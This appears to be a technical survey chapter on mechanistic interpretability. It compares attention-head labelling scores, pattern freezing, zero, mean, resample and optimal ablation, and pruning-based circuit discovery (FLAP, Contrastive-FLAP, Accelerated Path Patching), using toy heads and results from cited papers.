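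The experiments used two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are encoders, so every position can read from the whole text, including what comes after it. Hassid and colleagues did not change the models' other weights, and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. With all patterns frozen, performance was on average 8% lower than that of the intact models.

They also compared freezing with deleting the heads. The table gives their scores for the smaller RoBERTa model. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from these scores, which have only two decimals.

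| Task | Intact | Patterns frozen | Heads deleted | Loss from freezing, as a share of the loss from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 9% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 42% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 60% |
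| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 75% |

To recognise names of people, places and organisations, the model relies heavily on its attention heads but hardly at all on their attention changing with the input. Deleting the heads lowers the score by 0.35, but fixed attention patterns recover all but 0.03 of that, so a researcher who only deleted heads might wrongly credit the drop to context-sensitive attention. For inference between sentences, deleting heads lowers the score much less, and freezing the patterns alone causes most of that drop. The 8% average hides these differences between tasks, and on CoLA, freezing lowered the score by a third.

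The fixed patterns had to suit the individual heads. When Hassid and colleagues gave every head the same pattern, with weights that declined with distance, the named-entity score was 0.77 instead of 0.89. Averaging the patterns over the MNLI texts instead of each task's own texts changed the scores by only 0.01 at most. In about 90% of the average patterns, most tokens attended to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of the patterns put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the input.

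Freezing can also be used to rank heads. Hassid and colleagues let each head use a mixture $\lambda A + (1-\lambda)C$, where $A$ is its ordinary pattern and $C$ is its average pattern, and learned $\lambda$ together with the classifier. A small $\lambda$ means that the head's pattern doesn't need to vary with the input for that task. When they froze the half of the heads with the smallest $\lambda$, performance fell little or not at all in almost all cases. Freezing the heads with the largest $\lambda$ first reduced performance more than freezing heads at random.

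Two features of the experiment may make the models look less dependent on changing patterns than they are. The classifier was trained on the altered model, so it could learn to compensate for the change. Freezing also hurt the models more when they had to predict hidden words, their original training task. The logarithm of their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task rather than to a greater need for attention. As support, they cite a rise of only 0.44 for ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different objective.

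The 8% figure may not hold for current language models. They are decoders, in which each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, and researchers usually test them on next-token prediction, the task they were trained for. The encoders that originally performed better also lost more from freezing, which suggests that newer models might lose more.

Freezing doesn't identify the heads that a task needs. A perfect previous-token head has the same attention pattern before and after freezing, so freezing it doesn't change the model's output, even if the model would fail without the head. Freezing a head that contributes nothing also leaves the output unchanged.

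### Classifying heads by where they attend

The most common measurements are attention statistics. A previous-token score is the average attention weight on the preceding position, and a first-token score is the average weight on the first position. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) applies such scores to all 192 heads of a language model, using 50 short stories, each cut to 64 tokens. Its induction score is the attention to positions that follow an earlier match for the current text. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12.

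In ordinary text, it is hard to tell induction apart from other reasons for attending to a word. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) avoids this problem by using sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the second half, the earlier occurrence of the current token is always 100 positions back, and the token after it is 99 back. The duplicate-token score is therefore the average attention at a distance of 100, and the induction score is the average at a distance of 99. The paper averages both scores over 128 such sequences.

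Researchers need a threshold to turn a score into a label, and the choice can matter a lot. In *Measuring Affinity*, three duplicate-token heads scored well above the rest, but the scores of previous-token and induction heads declined gradually from one head to the next. In a gradual ranking, the heads just above and below any threshold behave almost alike.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) labels heads by a ratio instead of a raw attention weight. On sequences of 256 tokens that end in a repeated token, Xu measures the attention from the last position to a target, such as the first token, and divides it by a baseline of $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. Each head gets the label with the highest ratio, if that ratio is at least 30. A head needs a ratio of at least 50 to belong to an induction circuit and at least 100 to belong to a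 previous-token circuit.

Under the formula as printed, a ratio of 30 with a single target corresponds to about 12% of the head's attention. That formula can't produce a ratio above 255, but Xu reports 27,776 for a previous-token head in one model and almost 100 million for one in another. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu divides by the attention a head gives to other positions, and that is probably the baseline here too. With that baseline, a ratio of 30 corresponds to about 10.5% of the attention, and 27,776 to about 99%. The two previous-token heads would then be close to ideal, but a head that barely qualifies for a label may give almost 90% of its attention to other positions.

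The names of scores can also be misleading. The "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which other papers call the duplicate-token pattern. By the usual definition of induction, with a threshold of 0.15, 100 of the 1,088 heads in the paper's five models are induction heads.

### How many heads attend to the first token

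Xu found that 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78% of those in OLMo 1B, two open language models, were first-token heads. The share was 20% in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported shares of 35% to 63% in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured the average attention from the position where the model makes its prediction, in a task of continuing a repeated sequence.

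These figures aren't directly comparable, because the prompts and the definitions of a first-token head differ. They also don't mean that most heads in these models are dormant, since at Xu's threshold a head could count as a first-token head while giving the first token an eighth of its attention and spreading the rest over the text.

Even a stricter rule can miss heads that researchers want to exclude. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) considers counting a head as a sink if every position gives the first token its largest weight. Sinks form gradually during training, so this rule misses heads that are still becoming sinks. The paper instead compares two checkpoints, one from before a new ability appears and one from after, and excludes every head whose attention to the first token increased at all positions from the first checkpoint to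 the second. This suits a study of how abilities arise, but because it tests for a change during training, it could miss a head that was already a stable sink at the first checkpoint.

The result also depends on the positions at which researchers measure attention. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), small models learned an induction task, and some of their induction heads also acted as sinks. The paper measures attention to the start marker only at positions where the model has no basis for a prediction, and calls a head a sink if that attention averages above 0.9. The same head could count as an induction head if it were measured at positions where there is a match.

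### Heads with more than one pattern

Larger models have such heads too. In Pythia 410M, Xu found a head (layer 11, head 14) with a first-token ratio of 287 and an induction ratio of 124. These ratios correspond to roughly 43–53% of its attention on the first token and 19–33% on the induction target, depending on which positions the baseline includes. The head's main label is "first-token" because that ratio is higher, so a search for induction heads by main label alone would miss it. Xu therefore screens every head for the pattern of interest, whatever its main label.

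The numbers don't show what this head does on any single prompt. It might always split its attention in about the same way, with a pattern that is nearly fixed relative to the match. Or it might switch, attending almost entirely to the first token on some prompts and to the induction target on others. Both would give the same average. Any score that averages attention over prompts has this problem. For example, an average of 0.5 on the previous token can come from a weight of 0.5 on every prompt, or from 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Researchers need the spread of the weights across prompts, as well as their mean, to tell these cases apart.

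Xu checked whether labels depend on the position at which attention is measured. In the 124-million-parameter model, 7 of 9 previous-token heads and 11 of 14 heads that attend to the current position kept their label at all five positions tested. The other five heads changed label, mostly between these two classes. The check used only one kind of artificial sequence, so it provides little evidence about how the heads behave on other text.

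### Variation in the output

All of these methods start from attention weights. Xu also uses a measure based on what a head writes. It takes the head's output at one position on each of many prompts, stacks these vectors into a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, the measure is

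$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Xu calls this the participation ratio. It is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and $m$ if they are spread evenly over $m$ directions. A head with constant output therefore has a ratio of 1.

Xu tracked this ratio while a small model learned to repeat a code word from earlier in a text. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratios for four heads in the first layer rose from between 1.6 and 2.7 to between 21 and 25. By the end of that period, the model could do the task. Later in training, these heads gave 14% to 27% of their attention to the code word's earlier position, while no other head in the layer gave it more than about 6%. In this case, the heads' output became more varied because they had begun to attend to different places in different texts.

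But a head's output can vary just as much when its attention pattern is fixed. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu ranked all 144 heads by their participation ratio, summed over training. Of the top 30, 14 mainly attended to their own position, 9 to the previous token and 5 to the induction target, and 2 fitted no class. So 23 of the 30 had labels that refer to a fixed relative position. Xu describes the measure as an indicator of "sustained content-dependent computation", which fits these heads' outputs better than their attention patterns.

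The participation ratio can also miss variation. Suppose a head writes a large constant vector plus a varying part a tenth as long, spread evenly over 20 other directions. Its ratio is only about 1.1, though the varying part may contain everything the task needs. The ratio also ignores the size of the output, so a head that writes almost nothing can have a high ratio if its outputs point in many directions.

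None of these measurements shows that a head matters to a task. Permutation scores and attention statistics don't measure what the head writes, and the participation ratio doesn't measure whether later components use that output. Xu calls each step of the procedure "unsound on its own" and therefore then ablates the selected heads, comparing the effect with that of ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

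## What each kind of ablation removes from each kind of head

Ablating a head means replacing its output $h$ with another vector $h'$, and ablation methods differ in which vector they use. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt, some methods will always give it a score of zero, even if the model fails without it.

### The replacement values

Zero ablation sets $h' = 0$, which removes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Later layers may never have worked without that part during training. All components read from the same running vector, so zeroing a head that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that matter for it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more aggressive than mean ablation. In its experiments, a small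 submodel needed more components to keep working on a task under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Mean ablation replaces $h$ with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies within the set and keeps what its prompts have in common. What it keeps depends on how the researcher averages. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each sentence template to keep grammatical information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged separately for each token position but pooled the later positions. Without pooling, if only one prompt in the set had a 20th token, the "average" at that position would be that prompt's own value. An average can also be a vector that the head never writes on any prompt, so it too can put the model in an unfamiliar state.

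Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, which may be a random one or the corrupted partner of the clean prompt. The head does produce this vector, but it contains information about the wrong prompt, which may contradict what other heads are writing. Li and Janson call the damage from this misleading information "spoofing" and the loss of the original information "deletion". In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs, one from each class, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier should give each class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong class and the loss is infinite.

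Pattern freezing, which Hassid and colleagues used on encoders, keeps the content of the current prompt and replaces only the attention pattern, so $h' = \bar{A}V_c$, where $\bar{A}$ is the head's average pattern. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the replacement is a weighted average of value vectors from the prompt. This can still be misleading. For example, an induction head should write almost nothing when there is no match, but under its average pattern it copies some of whatever word is in the usual place. Li and Janson also mention a study in which Singh and colleagues set a pattern by hand to make the head copy from the previous token. That intervention would leave a perfect previous-token head unchanged.

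### Why a constant output goes unnoticed

Let $L(h)$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt as a function of one head's output, and let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be its outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt. For a small change,

$$L(h') - L(h_c) \approx \nabla L \cdot (h' - h_c) .$$

Replacing a head's output changes the answer by roughly the change in that output times the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to the output. Some fast methods for finding circuits use this approximation instead of running every replacement.

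For a constant-output head, $h_r = h_c$, so resampling from the corrupted prompt has exactly zero effect, however large the gradient is. Mean ablation also has exactly zero effect, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector. Restoring clean values in a corrupted run doesn't reveal the head either. Zhang and Nanda point out in a footnote that a head the intervention doesn't affect won't show up on any metric.

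Under zero ablation, the change is $-h_c$ and the effect is about $-\nabla L \cdot h_c$, which can be large.

Resampling also has little effect on a head whose output is nearly constant. If a head always puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the first token, then by the earlier bound its outputs differ by at most $2\varepsilon D$ between prompts, so resampling changes the logit difference by at most about $2\varepsilon D\,\|\nabla L\|$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and both $D$ and the length of the first token's value vector are 1, this limit is $0.1\,\|\nabla L\|$. Zero ablation of the same head could change the logit difference by about ten times as much.

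A fixed attention pattern doesn't cause this problem by itself. A context-insensitive head has the same pattern $A$ on both prompts, so resampling changes its output by $A(V_r - V_c)$. The effect of resampling is about $\nabla L \cdot A(V_r - V_c)$, which is zero only if the content is the same or the answer isn't sensitive to the change. Wang and colleagues could therefore find previous-token heads by path patching, because their corrupted prompts changed every name.

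The enormous activations that Sun and colleagues studied in Llama 2 7B are an example of constants that matter, although they are entries of the running vector and not the output of a head. When the researchers fixed these activations at their means, accuracy stayed the same, but when they set them to zero, accuracy fell by almost half. A researcher who used only mean ablation would have concluded that the model didn't need them. This result may not hold for other models, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses the same two tests to check whether such activations always act as fixed biases.

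### The three toy heads under each method

The toy heads from earlier show how much the methods' results can differ. The clean prompt is "run Mary run" and the corrupted prompt is "run Alex fast". The first coordinate of a head's output supports "Mary" and the second supports "Alex", so we use the first minus the second in place of the logit difference. The table gives the drop in this score on the clean prompt when we ablate one head.

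| Method | Previous-token head | Induction head | First-token head (constant output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean over the two prompts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Resampling from the corrupted prompt | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Freezing the averaged pattern | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The previous-token head writes (0.9, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0.9) on the corrupted one. Resampling removes its support for "Mary" and adds equal support for "Alex", so the drop is twice the head's contribution. Its average output is (0.45, 0.45), which supports both names equally.

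The induction head writes (0.8, 0) on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, so resampling and zero ablation have the same effect. Its average output is (0.4, 0). Its average attention pattern puts 0.6 on the first word and 0.4 on the name, so freezing the pattern also gives an output of (0.4, 0).

The first-token head contributes 0.5 to the score, but only zero ablation shows this. The previous-token head has the largest effect in the first three rows and none in the last. Comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single row. If zero ablation lowers the score but resampling doesn't, the head's contribution is the same on both prompts. If resampling lowers the score but freezing the head's attention doesn't, the head matters because of what it reads, and its attention doesn't need to change between prompts.

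The row for mean ablation also depends on the reference set. If the second prompt were "run Alex run", the induction head would write (0, 0.8) on it, its average output would be (0.4, 0.4), and mean ablation would cause a drop of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If half the prompts started with "walk" instead of "run", and the first-token head's value vector for "walk" were (0, 0), its average output would be (0.25, 0) and mean ablation would cause a drop of 0.25. Mean ablation over a wider reference set can therefore reveal the contribution of a head that looks constant on a narrow one, without zero ablation.

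Reading the answer off two coordinates is a simplification. In a real model, a head's output passes through later layers, which can amplify it, cancel it or respond only above some threshold. A previous-token head in an induction circuit affects the answer indirectly, by changing where a later head attends. When a head is ablated, other heads may compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

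The score itself misses a head that raises both names equally. If a head wrote (0.5, 0.5), ablating it by any method would leave the difference unchanged. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage of the logit difference, because they think a head that raises the scores of all names shouldn't count as part of the circuit for choosing between them.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on a single scale. Let a component have the activation $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. A replacement value $v$ then has the dose

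$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a} .$$

The clean value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. Replacing the clean value with the mean over the two toy prompts, which is the midpoint, changes the dose by 1, and resampling from the partner changes it by 2. If the answer depends linearly on the head's output, resampling therefore changes the answer exactly twice as much as mean ablation, as it does in the table.

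The dose of zero ablation depends on the component. The previous-token head's contribution to the score goes from 0.9 to −0.9. Zero is the midpoint of that range, so zero ablation gives the same result as mean ablation. The induction head's contribution goes from 0.8 to 0. Zero is the end of that range, a dose of −1, so zero ablation gives the same result as resampling.

The dose of zero can be extreme for a component that hardly varies. If its activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the partner, the midpoint is 4.5 and zero has a dose of −9. This dose grows in magnitude as the two values get closer, and it is undefined if they are equal. Zero ablation thus detects nearly constant components by pushing them far outside the range they cover on these prompts, so the damage may overstate their contribution.

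Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the dose of these neurons and measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contributions followed roughly straight lines. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at $\pm\tfrac12$ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. These results support a linear approximation when the replacement value is within the natural range, but not when it is a zero far outside that range.

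The experiment also bears on compensation. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 52 reliably worked against them, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. That share isn't representative of these models, because the researchers had picked directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. A counterweight already opposes the core in the intact model, and when an ablation weakens the core's signal, the opposition weakens too. The verdict therefore changes less than the core's own contribution would suggest. If the response is linear, a swap reduces the opposition by twice as much as a move to the midpoint does. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test behaved this way.

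The experiment identified the core neurons by swapping values between paired statements. Swapping has no effect on a component with the same value on both statements, so the experiment can't show how much of the verdict depends on constant values.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could do without the information in a component. Their answer is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. They measure damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the ablated model's predictions are from those of the intact model. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M_a(x)$ its prediction when the component's output is $a$, the best constant is

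$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_a(x)\big) .$$

Gradient descent adjusts the constant, starting from the mean. Each early token position has its own constant, and the later positions share one.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of individual constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Zero, the mean and the output on a random prompt are all independent of the prompt. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of $a^*$ to spoofing. The output on a corrupted partner does depend on the prompt. The partner shares most of its words with the clean prompt, so its output can still carry useful information.

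Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task by ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time. They made the corrupted version of each prompt by replacing the names with random, distinct ones.

| | Zero | Mean | Random prompt | Corrupted partner | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
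| Loss from the optimal constant as a share of this method's loss (median) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with the corrupted partner | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant does about a ninth of the damage that replacing it with zero does. The medians also suggest that, for a typical component, random resampling does nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation. This is roughly the expected ratio for small changes, where the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If $h$ and $h'$ come from independent prompts, the average of $\|h' - h\|^2$ is twice the average squared distance from the mean.

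Ablating the median component does similar damage with the corrupted partner and the optimal constant, but the average loss is more than eight times as high with the partner. A few components must account for most of that gap. They are probably components that handle names, because the partner inserts wrong names while the constant can stay neutral.

Li and Janson treat the corrupted partner as the best of the earlier methods, so they count agreement with it in favour of optimal ablation. But the two methods must agree on any head that always writes the same vector $c$, because both $a^* = c$ and the partner's value reproduce the intact model exactly and give zero loss. Zero ablation's results would differ from both if it exaggerated the importance of some components, but also if it measured constant contributions that the other methods don't measure. The correlation of 0.590 is consistent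 with either explanation.

Li and Janson prove that when the model is linear in the component's output and the loss is the squared error, the optimal constant is the mean. Optimal ablation would therefore remove 0.9, 0.4 and 0 from the toy heads, the same as mean ablation. In Li and Janson's terms, the 0.5 that the first-token head loses under zero ablation is entirely spoofing. That follows from their question, because a constant contains no information about the prompt. But an account of how the model arrives at its score for "Mary" would still have to include the 0.5.

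The fitted constant can also contain information about the task as a whole. If "she" were the right answer on most prompts in a test set, a constant that raised the score of "she" would lower the loss even though it is the same for every prompt. A low loss would then partly reflect how often each answer is correct in the set.

### The corrupted prompt decides which heads can be found

For resample ablation and path patching, the researcher must choose which words to change. In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, for example, an induction head depends on what a previous-token head writes at the "and" in "John and Mary".

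If the corrupted prompt replaces only the second "John" with "Alex", the previous-token head writes the same vector at "and" on both prompts. Path patching from this head to the induction head's keys at "and" therefore has exactly zero effect.

Now suppose the corrupted prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol bought a drink for". At "and", the previous-token head writes information about "Alice". Path patching puts this into the clean run, where the induction head's query at the second "John" matches keys for "John". The key at "and" no longer matches, so the induction head attends to it less, the signal weakens and the logit difference falls. The previous-token head has the same attention pattern as before, and path patching detects it only because of the choice of names.

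The choice affects context-sensitive heads too. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they replaced the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of patching they tried. They suggest that replacing the second "John" traces which name is the indirect object and where it is, whereas changing the first two names shows where the model processes the names themselves.

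In one task studied by Andersen and colleagues, the choice of corrupted prompt hides a head's contribution. The clean prompt is "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", and the model should complete the name with "aire". The corrupted prompt differs only in ending with "Tr" instead of "Cl", so every head writes the same vector on both prompts at every position except the last. In the usual induction mechanism, a previous-token head must write information about "Cl" at the position of "aire" so that the induction head can find it. Path patching on this pair gives that contribution a score of exactly zero. Testing the finished circuit would not reveal the omission either, because Andersen and colleagues give heads outside the circuit their outputs from the corrupted prompt, which are the same as the clean outputs at that position.

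Heimersheim and Nanda list what different changes to an indirect-object sentence can trace:

| Change | What it traces |
|---|---|
| Replace one or more names but keep the structure | Where the model represents the names |
| Swap the roles of the two names but keep their places | The name and position of the indirect object |
| Swap the places of the two names but keep their roles | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
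| Remove the repetition by changing one name | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Change all the names | All the relevant components |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these show what information each component carries, and wide changes for testing a finished circuit. A wide set of corrupted prompts should vary everything that the proposed circuit is supposed to use. Like Zhang and Nanda, they also advise trying several sets of corrupted prompts.

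Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where suitable replacement words exist, because noise can put the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", they kept the same pattern with the names' roles reversed. Under noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values fully recovered the logit difference after a word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. One duplicate-token head, 0.10, appeared to harm performance under noise, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

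Resampling the names cannot detect a head whose output doesn't depend on them. For example, if every text begins with the same start marker, resampling will never detect a head that reads only from that marker.

### When zero is the right replacement

The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero has no special meaning for a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls the value arbitrary but uses zero ablation in its main experiments, then repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. Li and Janson note that training a model with dropout could give zero a meaning, because dropout switches off random components during training and the rest adapt to their absence. But that would produce a different model, which would probably spread each function over many components and be harder to explain.

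Zero ablation is also less specific than resampling. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component can hurt performance because the component deals with English, with statements about places or with the Colosseum in particular. Resampling from "The Louvre is in" keeps the language and the type of statement fixed, so any effect must involve the landmark. This is appropriate for studying how the model tells one landmark from another, because the parts that stay constant are irrelevant to that question.

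A weaker objection to zero ablation is that it puts the model in a state that never normally occurs. Li and Janson argue that almost any change to a single component does this, because a network's components are so interdependent that changing one alone produces a combination that wouldn't otherwise arise. They argue that an ablation should be judged by how the later layers respond. By that standard, zero ablation often does worse than mean ablation, but neither is safe in principle.

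Zero ablation is the right test of whether a model can work without a head, which matters to someone who wants to delete heads to make the model smaller. It also matters for explanation, because mean ablation leaves a head's constant contribution in the model. A circuit that passes a mean-ablation test may therefore depend on vectors from heads it doesn't list. An explanation that includes those vectors as fixed quantities is still sound, but one that omits them implies that the circuit is enough on its own, which the test hasn't shown.

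Using both methods shows which heads are affected, since a head that matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation must matter because of the constant part of its output. To test whether zero ablation exaggerates the importance of that part, a researcher could shrink the average output gradually instead of removing it at once. If the loss grows in proportion, as it would for the toy first-token head, the average output is supporting the answer much as a bias would. If the model works normally until the average output is almost gone and then fails abruptly, the later layers probably depend on its presence but not on its exact size.

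## How pruning methods choose which heads to keep

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, showed that models can lose many attention heads with little loss in performance. They set heads' outputs to zero in BERT and in a translation model. The translation model's encoder had 96 self-attention heads. When they removed one head at a time, only 8 of the removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. Across the whole model, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, cite this paper and one by Voita and colleagues from the same year among several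 that found that many heads, sometimes most, are dispensable.

To decide which heads to remove first, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output $h$ by a number $\xi$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone. A head's importance is the average size of the slope of the loss with respect to this number:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left|h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\right| .$$

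The quantity between the bars is a linear estimate of how zero ablation affects the loss, rather than the logit difference. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt can therefore get a high score. FLAP, the pruning method that Andersen and colleagues' work on circuits builds on, doesn't use the slope and gives such a head a score of zero.

### FLAP

*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents FLAP, a method for shrinking language models without retraining them. FLAP only needs to run the model on sample texts to compute its scores.

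A head first averages short vectors from the positions it attends to. A matrix $W_O$ then turns the result into the output that the head adds to the running vector. FLAP scores the entries of the short vector. Let $z_k$ be one entry, $\bar z_k$ its average over all sample texts and positions, and $w_k$ the column of $W_O$ that multiplies it. Replacing $z_k$ with its average changes the layer's output by $(\bar z_k - z_k)\,w_k$. The average squared length of this change is the entry's score:

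$$S_k = \mathrm{Var}(z_k)\,\|w_k\|^2 .$$

FLAP scores an entry by how much mean-ablating it changes the output of its own layer. The score doesn't depend on later layers, so an entry can score high even if nothing later in the model uses it. In attention layers, FLAP keeps or removes all of a head's entries together.

Raw scores differ greatly between layers, so FLAP subtracts the average score in each layer and divides by the standard deviation, separately for attention and feed-forward parts. It then applies one threshold to the whole model. Whether FLAP keeps a head depends partly on the other heads in its layer, because even in a layer where every head matters, the weaker ones score below average.

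FLAP adds a fixed vector to each pruned layer, equal to the average output of the removed parts, so the pruned model is a mean-ablated model with the averages built in. When An and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA-7B, perplexity was 31.80 with FLAP and 366.43 with an adapted version of Wanda, another pruning method, compared with 12.62 for the intact model. The added vectors helped more when more of the model was pruned.

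A head with the same output at every position of every text has zero variance, so FLAP removes it first. This is harmless for compression because the vector FLAP adds in its place reproduces the head's output exactly. A previous-token head usually gets a higher score because its output changes with the preceding word.

Andersen and colleagues left out the added vectors because they only wanted to know which heads FLAP would keep. Even without these vectors, their circuit test preserves the contribution of a discarded head whose output is constant, because it replaces each discarded head's output with that head's output on the corrupted prompt.

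FLAP's score uses variance, which measures distance from the average, so an activation that is large but steady scores low, even though An and colleagues' description of FLAP also suggests that large activations score high. They also tried a score that depends on the size of the activation, $\sum_i |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|$, where $X_j$ contains all the values of entry $j$ on the sample texts. With half of LLaMA-7B pruned, this score gave a perplexity of 34.09, close to FLAP's 31.80. The two scores are about equally good for compression, but a head with a large constant output scores high on the size-based score and low on FLAP's.

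### Two versions of Contrastive-FLAP

FLAP's score depends on the task only through the choice of sample texts. To find heads that matter for a specific task, Andersen and colleagues introduced Contrastive-FLAP, which compares clean and corrupted prompts. Their paper describes it in two different ways. In the main text, the score is

$$|W| \cdot \|X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}}\| ,$$

which is the size-based score above, applied to the difference between the activations on paired prompts. In the appendix, the algorithm computes a FLAP score on the clean prompts and another on the corrupted prompts, and takes the absolute difference between the two scores.

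The toy heads from earlier show how much this matters. The clean prompts are "run Mary run" and "run Alex run", and their corrupted versions are "run Alex fast" and "run Mary fast", respectively. The table uses the heads' outputs at the last position, with all weights set to 1.

| Head | FLAP score, clean prompts | FLAP score, corrupted prompts | Difference of the scores (appendix) | Size of the difference in output (main text) |
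|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Induction head | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| First-token head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The previous-token head writes (0.9, 0) after "Mary" and (0, 0.9) after "Alex". Its output changes a lot within each pair, so it scores highest under the main-text version. But its output varies as much over the corrupted prompts as over the clean ones, so it scores zero under the appendix version. Using lengths instead of variances gives the same result, since the output has length 0.9 on every prompt.

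When the corrupted prompts change the names, whether a previous-token head is kept therefore depends on which version of the formula is used. Andersen and colleagues claim that context-insensitive heads get negligible scores. In this example, that is true for the appendix version but not for the formula printed next to the claim. They don't state which version produced their results, so anyone who reuses the method should check the released code.

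The appendix version can also miss context-sensitive heads. Suppose a head writes the same vector whenever a word is repeated and nothing otherwise. At the last position of these prompts, its output doesn't vary within the clean set or within the corrupted set. Both variances are zero, so their difference is zero, even though the head's output perfectly separates the two sets. In practice, FLAP's variance also includes differences between positions, which would probably give such a head a nonzero score, but the main-text version detects the head directly.

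With some corrupted prompts, the choice of version makes no difference. In the name-completion task, the two prompts differ only in their last token. A perfect previous-token head therefore writes the same vectors for both prompts, and both versions give it zero.

### Accelerated Path Patching

Pruning alone gave circuits that were larger than those from path patching at similar performance. Andersen and colleagues therefore use pruning to narrow the search, in a procedure they call Accelerated Path Patching:

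1. Prune the model with ordinary FLAP.
2. Prune it separately with Contrastive-FLAP.
3. Merge the two sets of surviving heads.
4. Run path patching on the merged set only.

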